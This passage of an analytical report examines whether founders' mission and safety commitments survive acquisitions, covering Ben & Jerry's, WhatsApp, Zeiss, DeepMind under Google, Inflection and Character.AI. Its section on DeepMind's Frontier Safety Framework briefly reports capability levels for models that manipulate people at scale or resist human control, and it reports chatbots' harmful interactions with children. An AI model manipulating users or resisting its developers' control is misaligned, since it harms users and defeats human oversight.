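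The Foundation joined the directors' lawsuit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped its funding. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum said it remained committed to funding the charity and that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The Foundation objects to new conditions, including limits on its trustees' terms and on their criticism of Magnum. Some of these conditions have a basis in the 2000 agreement, which already barred trustees from disparaging Ben & Jerry's or its management. The agreement set a precise donation amount, but after the first ten years it let the company stop donating if Unilever reasonably found the Foundation's activities or performance unacceptable.

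### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors and the Foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf, without deciding whether Unilever had silenced anybody. He wrote that the board's powers under the agreement "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

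The claims that survived closely match the enforcement rights in the contract. The directors can challenge the new eligibility rules because the agreement lets individual directors enforce the clause on removal. They can also sue in their own names over payments due under the 2022 settlement, which they had signed. The claims about how Ben & Jerry's operates mostly failed. The directors had argued that their authority would be illusory if only a company under Unilever's control could enforce it. Judge Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and its inability to sue, but followed the contract's text.

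Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly to weaken the mission's independence (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may well share the founders' politics. A better test of their independence will come when they want to publish something Magnum opposes.

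By late October 2026, the independent board had five members. Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale and that a separation would reduce investment in the social mission. Cohen said he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

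The timing only partly fits imprinting theory. The changes to the board came within days of the split from Unilever, as the theory predicts for a new sensitive period. But the dispute that led to them began in 2021, when Unilever had owned Ben & Jerry's for 21 years. Amoral drift explains that date better, because it predicts that an owner will tolerate a mission until it becomes expensive.

### WhatsApp under Facebook

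WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had promised users that the app would carry no advertising and collect little personal data. When Facebook agreed to buy the company for about $19 billion in February 2014, Koum repeated the promise about advertising in a blog post. WhatsApp had no independent board to hold Facebook to that promise. Regulators were the strongest outside check. In April 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission warned both companies that breaking WhatsApp's privacy promises could count as illegal deception.

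WhatsApp's data stayed separate from Facebook's for two and a half years. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to target Facebook's advertisements better. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for ad targeting. Facebook paused that use in Europe a few months later under pressure from European regulators.

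In 2014, Facebook told European Commission officials reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, although its staff knew this was possible. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017, less than 1% of the purchase price, and left its approval of the merger in place. In 2021, Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data. WhatsApp challenged that fine in court.

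The promise about advertising lasted much longer. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after disagreements with Facebook over how WhatsApp should make money. Acton later said he had given up about $850 million in shares by leaving early. The founders' contract entitled them to all their shares at once if Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent, but Facebook disputed that its plans had gone that far. Even if the founders had won that argument, the clause would have compensated them but not stopped the advertisements. In June 2025, seven years after Koum left, Facebook, by then called Meta, announced advertisements in WhatsApp, in a tab separate from private chats.

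Under Facebook, WhatsApp also made an important privacy improvement by adding end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. WhatsApp began introducing it in November 2014 and completed it for all users in April 2016, four months before the change on data sharing. Encryption was still the default when WhatsApp introduced the advertisements.

These results make sense if the owner dropped the commitments it gained most from dropping. Facebook sold targeted advertising, and it could use phone numbers and activity records for this without reading any messages. Encryption therefore interfered with its business less than keeping the data separate would have. Encryption was also part of the software, so removing it would have required rebuilding the product, which security researchers could have noticed. The buyer of an AI developer may likewise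 strengthen the safety protections that customers value and drop those that restrict its main source of income.

### Zeiss and ownership by a foundation

Zeiss made a sale impossible, so it did not need a way to restrain a buyer. The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889, and by 1891 it owned the business. The foundation's 1896 statute also set out employees' rights, including paid holidays and pensions. These rights were unusual at the time and specific enough for an employee to know when the firm had violated them.

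In 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the Carl Zeiss Foundation's original factory in Jena, but the foundation continued to own the western company. In 2004 it turned Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott into separate stock corporations and kept all the shares in both, which its statute forbids it to sell. This ownership structure has lasted more than 130 years.

Companies with this kind of owner, often called an industrial foundation, are common in Denmark, where they include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies survive longer than others and change owners and managers less often. This suggests that Zeiss is not an isolated case. But founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already strong and would last longer under any owner. Survival rates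 also don't measure how well a mission lasts, because a company can survive for a century while its purpose changes.

The main drawbacks of this protection are that the founder gives up the proceeds of a sale and the company cannot freely raise money by selling shares. Zeiss could fund slow growth from its profits, but an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power would find it much harder to do so. The OpenAI Foundation owns only a minority of OpenAI Group.

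### The four questions compared

| Promise | Was it precise? | Who could enforce it? | What did it cost the owner? | How long did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's: directors choose their successors | Yes | Any sitting director | Tolerating a board it could not replace | 25 years; now in court |
| Ben & Jerry's: social mission | No | Only the companies that signed | Little until 2021, then political trouble | About 21 years without a public breach |
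| Ben & Jerry's: donations | Yes, with a way out after ten years | Only the companies that signed | About $2.8 million a year | About 25 years, until Magnum stopped the funding |
| WhatsApp: data kept separate | Partly | Regulators, after the event | Better-targeted advertising | Two and a half years |
| WhatsApp: no advertising | Yes | Regulators, in part; the founders could claim only their shares | Revenue from a very large audience | 11 years |
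| WhatsApp: encryption | Yes | Nobody in particular, though removal would be visible | Little | Still in place in 2025 |
| Zeiss: no sale of the company | Yes | The foundation and its state supervisors | The proceeds of a sale | More than 130 years |

What a commitment cost the owner explains the outcomes in this table better than how precisely it was worded. Meta dropped the promise of "no advertising" even though it was clear. Ben & Jerry's vague social mission lasted about twice as long because it helped to sell ice cream for most of that time. Precise wording mattered more once the relationship between Ben & Jerry's and its owner had broken down, because the directors could still go to court over specific payments and a specific rule on removal.

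The right to enforce a promise matters most when keeping it becomes expensive. Ben & Jerry's independent board had many responsibilities, but its directors could not sue to enforce most of them. An AI laboratory negotiating for a safety board, as DeepMind did with its ethics board, would need to settle who can sue if the buyer ignores the board, who chooses its members, and whether the buyer can change the eligibility rules.

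### The bias in hand-picked cases

A handful of case histories can show what is possible after an acquisition, but not how often it happens. At Ben & Jerry's, the buyer left the mission largely alone for two decades, and a new parent company then used eligibility rules to remove directors it had promised not to remove. The cases also have no comparison group, so nobody knows what an independent Ben & Jerry's would have done in 2021, or whether an independent WhatsApp would have needed advertising.

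Researchers also hear mostly about the companies that quarrel in public. Suppose that 100 mission-driven companies are sold. Sixty owners quietly keep their promises, thirty quietly drop them and ten end up in court. Someone who relied on court records would see only the ten disputed sales and might conclude that buyers almost never keep their word. They would also miss thirty of the forty failures. People write about Zeiss because it lasted, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

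Court records are one-sided too. The most damaging claims about Unilever come from its opponents' brief, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Even so, outsiders know about the alleged threats to Stever only because the independent directors sued. If a chief executive had agreed to drop a statement after one private phone call, there would be no record of it.

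## DeepMind's conditions of sale and what became of them

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and no other prominent AI laboratory has belonged to its buyer for as long. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010 to build AGI. When they sold it, they asked Google to accept limits on the use of their technology and a board to oversee ethics and safety. By late 2026 the board had long since stopped meeting and Google was supplying AI to the American military for classified work, but DeepMind's research on AI safety had grown.

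### The conditions of 2014

Google and DeepMind have not published the terms of the sale, so outsiders know them only from what people have said since. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in January 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Other accounts describe a ban on weapons and surveillance. Software that plans an army's supply routes would fall under the first version but not the second. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which version is right, whether the ban had an end date, or who could sue over a breach.

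The evidence for the ethics and safety board is better. News reports mentioned it at the time of the sale, and Hassabis confirmed it to Levy. In 2019 the Economist's sister magazine, 1843, described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to the magazine's unnamed source, it gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. That is a much stronger power than a right to advise, but it would have no effect until AGI existed.

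Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had invested in DeepMind, said that Google's offer was not the highest. If he is right, the founders accepted less money to get something else. That probably included the safety conditions, though Google could also offer more computing power than almost any other buyer.

### The ethics board's only meeting

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book therefore has details that nobody else has reported, but it relies heavily on one side of the negotiations.

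The board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk was a board member, and four months later he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. A company can hardly show its most sensitive research to someone who is backing a competitor, so the choice of members made the board fragile from the start.

### Plans for an independent DeepMind

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate company in the same group. Mallaby describes a plan for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

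Neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have controlled this board alone, because each would have had three of the nine seats and needed the votes of two independent members for a majority. The plan's value to DeepMind therefore depended on who chose the independent members and whether Alphabet could replace them. The agreement Ben & Jerry's had settled both points in detail, but the company still ended up in court over who could serve on its board.

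The negotiations produced a term sheet in 2016. This is a summary of a deal's main points, written before the full contract, and either side can usually still withdraw. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected to the plan. He was rebuilding Google's products around AI, which gave him a reason to keep the company's best-known AI laboratory close.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to support DeepMind's independence. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million (roughly $630 million) for 2018, so the pledge could have replaced Google's money for less than two years at that rate. If the talks failed, the founders could have used Hoffman's money to start a new laboratory and invite their colleagues to join it, but they could not have taken DeepMind with them because Google owned all of its shares.

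The founders wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", which would answer to the world and not only to shareholders. By 2018 the terms under discussion included $15 billion of funding from Alphabet, its parent, fifteen times Hoffman's pledge. DeepMind's position was weak because only Alphabet, the company it wanted independence from, could provide funding on this scale. As resource dependence theory would predict, the negotiations collapsed and DeepMind remained wholly owned by Alphabet.

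Mallaby's dates differ from those in the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the talks ended in 2021, probably because the two accounts describe different moments. The most ambitious terms date from 2018 and failed. The Journal's article, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), says that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort to win more autonomy was over. Staff then learned that no other version would replace the failed terms, though some talks may have continued in between. The negotiations lasted between three and six years, depending on which ending is counted.

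According to the Journal, the founders had considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis told staff on the same call that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that senior Google executives would fill most of the seats. Under the earlier plan, Alphabet would have had three of nine seats.

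### The health review panel

DeepMind's health division briefly had outside scrutiny that the rest of the company lacked. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, which included an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. The panel published its findings every year. In its 2018 report, the panel asked how far the division could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change if the current managers left.

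Both questions arose in practice within months, when DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the team behind the app would move to Google. The panel closed, and because DeepMind had set it up voluntarily, nobody outside the company had a right to keep it open.

The hospitals were in a stronger position than the reviewers, although the reviewers had more expertise in judging DeepMind's promises. DeepMind processed patients' records on the hospitals' behalf under contract, and each hospital could refuse to sign the new contract required before its arrangement could pass to Google.

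Suleyman, who had led DeepMind's health work and was one of the three people who negotiated the original conditions, left for a policy job at Google in December 2019. He later co-founded another AI company, Inflection.

### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind kept its own name, offices and chief executive for nine years after the sale. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier.

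The merger changed DeepMind's work more than the sale had. Before the merger, DeepMind was best known for scientific research and programs that played games. Afterwards its main job was to build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. The dialysis clinics in the American study adopted their buyers' practices within about six months, whereas DeepMind's separation protected it until Google needed its researchers for urgent work. Competition from OpenAI explains the timing better than the change of owner, although Google could not have ordered the merger without owning DeepMind.

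Merging the two groups also made the 2014 ban harder to apply. While DeepMind worked separately, people could at least identify the technology the ban covered. Gemini combines the work of both groups, and Google sells it to customers of every kind. A strict reading of the ban would cover Gemini because DeepMind's researchers helped build it, while a loose reading would cover almost nothing Google now sells.

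### Google's weapons and surveillance pledge

Google made a separate promise about weapons in 2018, which people often confuse with DeepMind's condition of sale. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google responded by publishing AI principles for the whole company. The principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

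This pledge was clearer than the 2014 ban because anyone could read it, but it was only a company policy, so Google could delete it without asking anyone. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed the commitment from its website in February 2025. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out any particular use.

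Hassabis endorsed the change in a blog post with James Manyika, another senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Rival states had made progress in AI since 2014, and that could be a sincere reason to change one's mind about military work. But the 2014 ban was meant to bind Google even if its managers changed their minds, and it could not do so once the founder who had negotiated it agreed with them.

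DeepMind staff had begun to worry about Google's conduct before the wording changed. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI. According to TIME, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that Google fired 28 employees that year over protests against Nimbus. Google had maintained that the project was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

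### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its AI on classified networks. IBTimes UK reports that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, where there is no "appropriate human oversight and control".

These restrictions are weaker than either of Google's earlier promises. The 2018 pledge ruled out AI for weapons, but the contract allows it with appropriate human oversight. The reported wording does not define "appropriate", and Google cannot enforce its own interpretation because the agreements give it and the other suppliers no right to control or veto the government's decisions, according to reporting cited in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

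Classified networks also make it harder for Google to see what its models do. Google's monitoring may detect misuse by an ordinary customer, but it receives no data from a model on a network cut off from the internet. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that the company seemed to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon used its AI. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* also reports his view that current models are not robust enough for this work. Google replied to the BBC that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and checks them against its AI principles.

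Google's ownership of DeepMind does not fully explain the contract. No older technology company owns OpenAI, yet Mint reports that it agreed to comparable terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. An independent DeepMind might have accepted or refused, but it would have made its own decision. Under the plan for a nine-member board, Alphabet would have needed two independent members to support the deal.

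### What the staff did

The contract led to the largest protest in DeepMind's history. In April, about 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind then voted 98% in favor of seeking formal recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, calls the effort a bid to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Only existing union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think.

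The employees asked Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give them the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The first two demands closely resemble the founders' conditions of twelve years earlier. Imprinting theory would explain this by saying that ordinary staff had absorbed the founding values and kept them after managers moved on. A simpler explanation is that people who dislike military work tend to ask for similar protections wherever they are. One employee told The National that colleagues who had joined to benefit humanity felt "betrayed", which at least suggests that the founding language had helped to attract them.

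In May, DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says that about 1,000 staff would qualify and that the company would be legally required to respect the result. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

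Winning the ballot might not give staff any say over military contracts. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports the company's legal argument that the union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies employees work on. If that argument succeeds, staff will still influence the company mainly by threatening to strike or leave. Steinhorn sympathises with the organisers in her newsletter, but her description of their bargaining power is plausible, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them.

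Some staff have already left. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. According to Financial Express, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, left in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. In these cases the company's conduct changed before the departures, so staff selection did not cause the change. It could still make a reversal less likely, because the people who leave over military work are the ones who would have argued against the next contract.

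### Safety research and the Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's work on preventing accidents and misuse has developed very differently from its promises about military use. Legg, who became its chief AGI scientist, had written about the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded the company. DeepMind still publishes extensively on the subject. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a set of tools that lets outside researchers examine the inner workings of some of Google's smaller models. A long paper from April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explains how the company plans to prevent severe harm from people who misuse a model and from models that act against their developers' wishes.

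DeepMind's AGI safety team also grew. Some of its members wrote in August 2024 that it had expanded by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024, which would make it about 90% larger than at the start of 2023. A bigger team is only indirect evidence of safer conduct, because it also has more models to test.

DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could help cause severe harm unless the company took precautions. One level covers models that would substantially help people planning attacks with biological or chemical weapons. DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching a level. When a test triggers an early warning, the company is supposed to prepare stronger protection against theft of the model and safeguards against its misuse. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had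 triggered the early warning for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level.

Google expanded the safety commitments in the framework in February 2025, the same week it dropped the weapons pledge. That September it revised the framework again, adding a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and more detail on models that might resist human control.

The framework and the weapons pledge address different dangers. The framework deals with what a model can do and how to stop the wrong people from using it, but does not limit which governments Google may sell to. It also costs Google less than the pledge did, because business customers want models that resist hackers and behave predictably, while the pledge ruled out a large category of sales. WhatsApp followed the same pattern under Facebook, where encryption survived but the separation of data ended early.

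The framework is also only a company policy. Google's own committees judge whether a model has reached a critical level and whether the precautions are adequate. The committees might be strict, but outsiders have to judge that from the reports Google publishes, and Google has faced criticism for publishing some of them late.

### The dispute over late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the first model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. People outside Google could therefore use the model for 22 days before they could read how Google had tested it. The first card was only six pages, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities.

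In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments include testing for severe risks, publishing a safety framework and being open about how it works in practice. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had described the March version of its model as experimental, and it published a fuller report once the model became generally available.

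The Seoul commitments exist to let outsiders judge a model's risks, and outsiders can't do that while the model is in use and its safety results are missing. Google can argue that a late safety report still complies, because the text sets no deadline. Calling the model "experimental" doesn't help Google's case much either, because the public can do the same things with the model whatever its label.

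The delay is hard to attribute to Google's ownership of DeepMind, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same spring without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies were releasing models quickly to keep up with each other. In November 2025, Google published a separate report on its Frontier Safety Framework tests for Gemini 3 Pro, so its reporting also improved without a change of owner.

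### Hassabis's case for influence over structures

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis concluded from the failed negotiations that influence inside the company protects safety better than formal structures do. He no longer regards DeepMind's lack of independence as a serious loss, because he thinks he can do more from a senior position at Google than a separate board could do from outside.

DeepMind's history partly supports his view. Its ethics board had impressive members and perhaps strong powers on paper, but it met only once. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, as it had a clear legal right to do, but took him back within days. Boards also depend on managers for information. The head of a laboratory sees a model months before its release and decides how many people test it and which problems they study.

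The merger with Google Brain further supports his case. An independent DeepMind would have governed only its own research, while Google Brain kept building models under Pichai. By staying, Hassabis took charge of all of Google's most advanced models. If he used that position to make them safer, the public may have been better protected than under his failed plan for independence.

The argument depends on Hassabis keeping that position, and in August 2026 he gave up much of it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and handed over his daily responsibilities. He told staff that he wanted to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory and developing Gemini. Kavukcuoglu does not have the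 title of chief executive and reports to Pichai (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

Hassabis may still have considerable influence. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news, although investors may also have been reacting to the departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which was announced the same day. But the chairman of a business unit has only the powers the parent company gives him, and Hassabis's influence now depends on whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu listen to him. Dean's reasons for leaving also raise doubts about Hassabis's case. Dean's new company is a public benefit corporation, and he told the New York Times that it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He was talking about scientific research, not safety, but after 27 years at Google he expected more freedom outside it.

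The other difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the argument. If Hassabis had persuaded Google to delay a dangerous model, he would probably have done it in private, and Google would have had no reason to announce it. The public record would look the same if he had tried and failed, or never tried. Even a visible delay is hard to interpret. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August 2026, but company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the reason.

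The Pentagon contract is the closest thing to a public test of Hassabis's influence, because it concerned the use that he had once persuaded Google to rule out. He may have opposed the contract and failed to stop it, or he may have supported it, in which case his influence no longer protected the original condition. He may also have won the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would mean that his presence improved the contract. Turner's account shows that at least some senior managers expected a different outcome, but not who argued for what.

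Employees could provide some of the missing evidence, but their contracts discourage it. According to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Kirsch wrote that staff are afraid to speak about safety because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Steinhorn reports that the clause lasts for life and that the company is considering changing it after Liguori made it public. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research and was delaying some generative AI papers for six months to protect its competitive position.

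A company can have both influence and formal powers, though Hassabis presents them as alternatives. A rule requiring the chief scientist's written approval for each major release would have strengthened Hassabis's position while he ran the laboratory, and would also have bound his successor. In an August memo, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and called for "absolute intention and velocity". When safety and speed conflict, he and Pichai can decide which takes priority without the consent of anyone outside Google.

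## Other AI companies that were bought, merged or hired away

Google kept DeepMind largely intact for nine years, but some later deals separated AI companies from their leaders. In 2024, Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection AI, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. Elon Musk combined his AI company, xAI, with two of his other businesses. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

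These cases are too few, too recent and too different from one another to show how a deal affects safety commitments on average. Musk controlled xAI before and after both of its deals, and Nvidia had not completed its purchase by early December 2026.

| Company | What it had promised | Deal | What the other side gets | Who controls the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | A public benefit, and safety tests for its most powerful models | Licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft, March 2024 | Almost all the staff and a licence to the technology | Its own board, with a new chief executive |
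| Character.AI | Content rules and a minimum age for users | Licence-and-hire deal with Google, August 2024 | The founders, some of the researchers and a licence | Its own board, with a new chief executive |
| xAI | A positive impact on society and the environment | Merger with X, March 2025; sale to SpaceX, February 2026 | The whole company | Musk, as before |
| Hugging Face | A platform open to everyone's models | Sale to Nvidia, agreed September 2026 | The whole company | Nvidia, if the sale closes |

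### Inflection AI and Microsoft

After leaving DeepMind and Google, Mustafa Suleyman founded Inflection in March 2022 with Reid Hoffman, who had once pledged $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, and its main product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind and supportive. In July 2023 Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, including some testing by outsiders, and to report publicly on the models' limitations.

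*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the deal. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the whole team moved. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. In return for a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and lent back some of the former staff for technical support during a transition period. The published decision omits the sums, but press reports put the total at about $650 million, most of it for the licence.

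Microsoft told the regulator that it had not wanted to buy Inflection because it already had a chatbot and did not need Pi's users or trademark. Without a purchase, Microsoft did not need to change Inflection's charter. Inflection's stockholders could still sue if the directors neglected the public benefit, but they had little reason to after receiving money from the deal, and a lawsuit could not have brought back the staff who had left.

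The White House commitments also stayed with Inflection, but they covered only models more powerful than any available in July 2023. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that Inflection was no longer trying to build the next generation of models, so its promise to test such models required no action. Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after losing the team that would have carried them out. Those commitments gave it until February 2025 to publish a safety framework, but it was not among the twelve developers that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later listed as having published one. The missing framework matters little to public safety if Inflection has no frontier models.

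Microsoft had signed both sets of commitments too, so Inflection's former staff still worked under the same voluntary promises. But Microsoft is an ordinary company whose directors have no stated public benefit to weigh. Some of Inflection's character may have moved with its founder, Suleyman. In October 2025, days after OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults, he said Microsoft would not build AI that offers it. This is only weak evidence that the commitment would survive if it lost Microsoft money, because Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and a cautious chatbot suits them.

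### Character.AI and Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built an advanced chatbot at Google, which declined to release it. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In interviews, Shazeer said that large companies worried too much about their brands to launch anything fun and that he wanted to get the technology to users quickly. Character.AI had rules against harmful content and a minimum age of 13 in the United States, but its founders had made no safety commitment comparable to Inflection's.

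Google hired both founders of Character.AI and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees in August 2024 and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. Most of the staff stayed, so Character.AI kept more of its ability to run and change its product than Inflection did.

The worst known harms to young users began before the deal. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the suicide that February of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with the company's chatbots. Another family later sued over the November 2023 death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. No court has tested the allegations at trial, but the Google deal could not have caused either death because both happened before it.

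Character.AI added protections after the founders left:

- In October 2024, on the day the Garcia lawsuit became public, it announced new safety measures for users under 18.
- In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.
- In March 2025 it began to offer parents a weekly summary of their children's use.
- In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

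The early measures did not work well. In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published results from 50 hours of conversations that adult researchers had held through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The company gave up much more when it banned open-ended chat, because the ban took its main product away from a group of loyal users.

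Lawsuits and regulators explain that change better than the founders' departure does. Texas opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and Google's parent, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT the same month, after a family sued it over a teenager's death, although its founders had not been hired away.

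The lawsuits also raised the question of whether a company that licenses technology and hires its inventors is responsible for what they built. Google argued that Character.AI was a separate company and that it had no part in designing the product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including those that Google had supplied a component of the product and had helped Character.AI cause harm. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Even so, the threat of liability had given both companies a reason to care about safety that did not depend on any founding promise.

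### Competition review of licence-and-hire deals

Competition authorities first had to decide whether these deals were mergers. The Competition and Markets Authority rejected Microsoft's argument that hiring people was not a merger, because the test in British law is whether a business's activities have come under someone else's control, even if the legal entity has not. It reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without skilled people to develop it, so a team's know-how can be the core of a business. With the licence, the team could continue work at Microsoft on the consumer products it had planned at Inflection.

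Under corporate law, Inflection's duty as a public benefit corporation bound only the legal entity, so it did not transfer to Microsoft when Inflection's activities did. British merger law, by contrast, can apply to the transfer of a business even if the legal entity isn't sold. A similar rule that attached safety commitments to a team and its technology would have made Microsoft responsible for Inflection's promises.

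According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the British regulator began reviewing the deal in July 2024 and cleared it that September. It considered whether the deal would weaken competition in chatbots or in the large models behind them, and neither question concerned Inflection's safety commitments. It found that Inflection's share of chatbot use was very small, and that rivals could copy Pi's main attraction, its emotional intelligence, if users came to value it.

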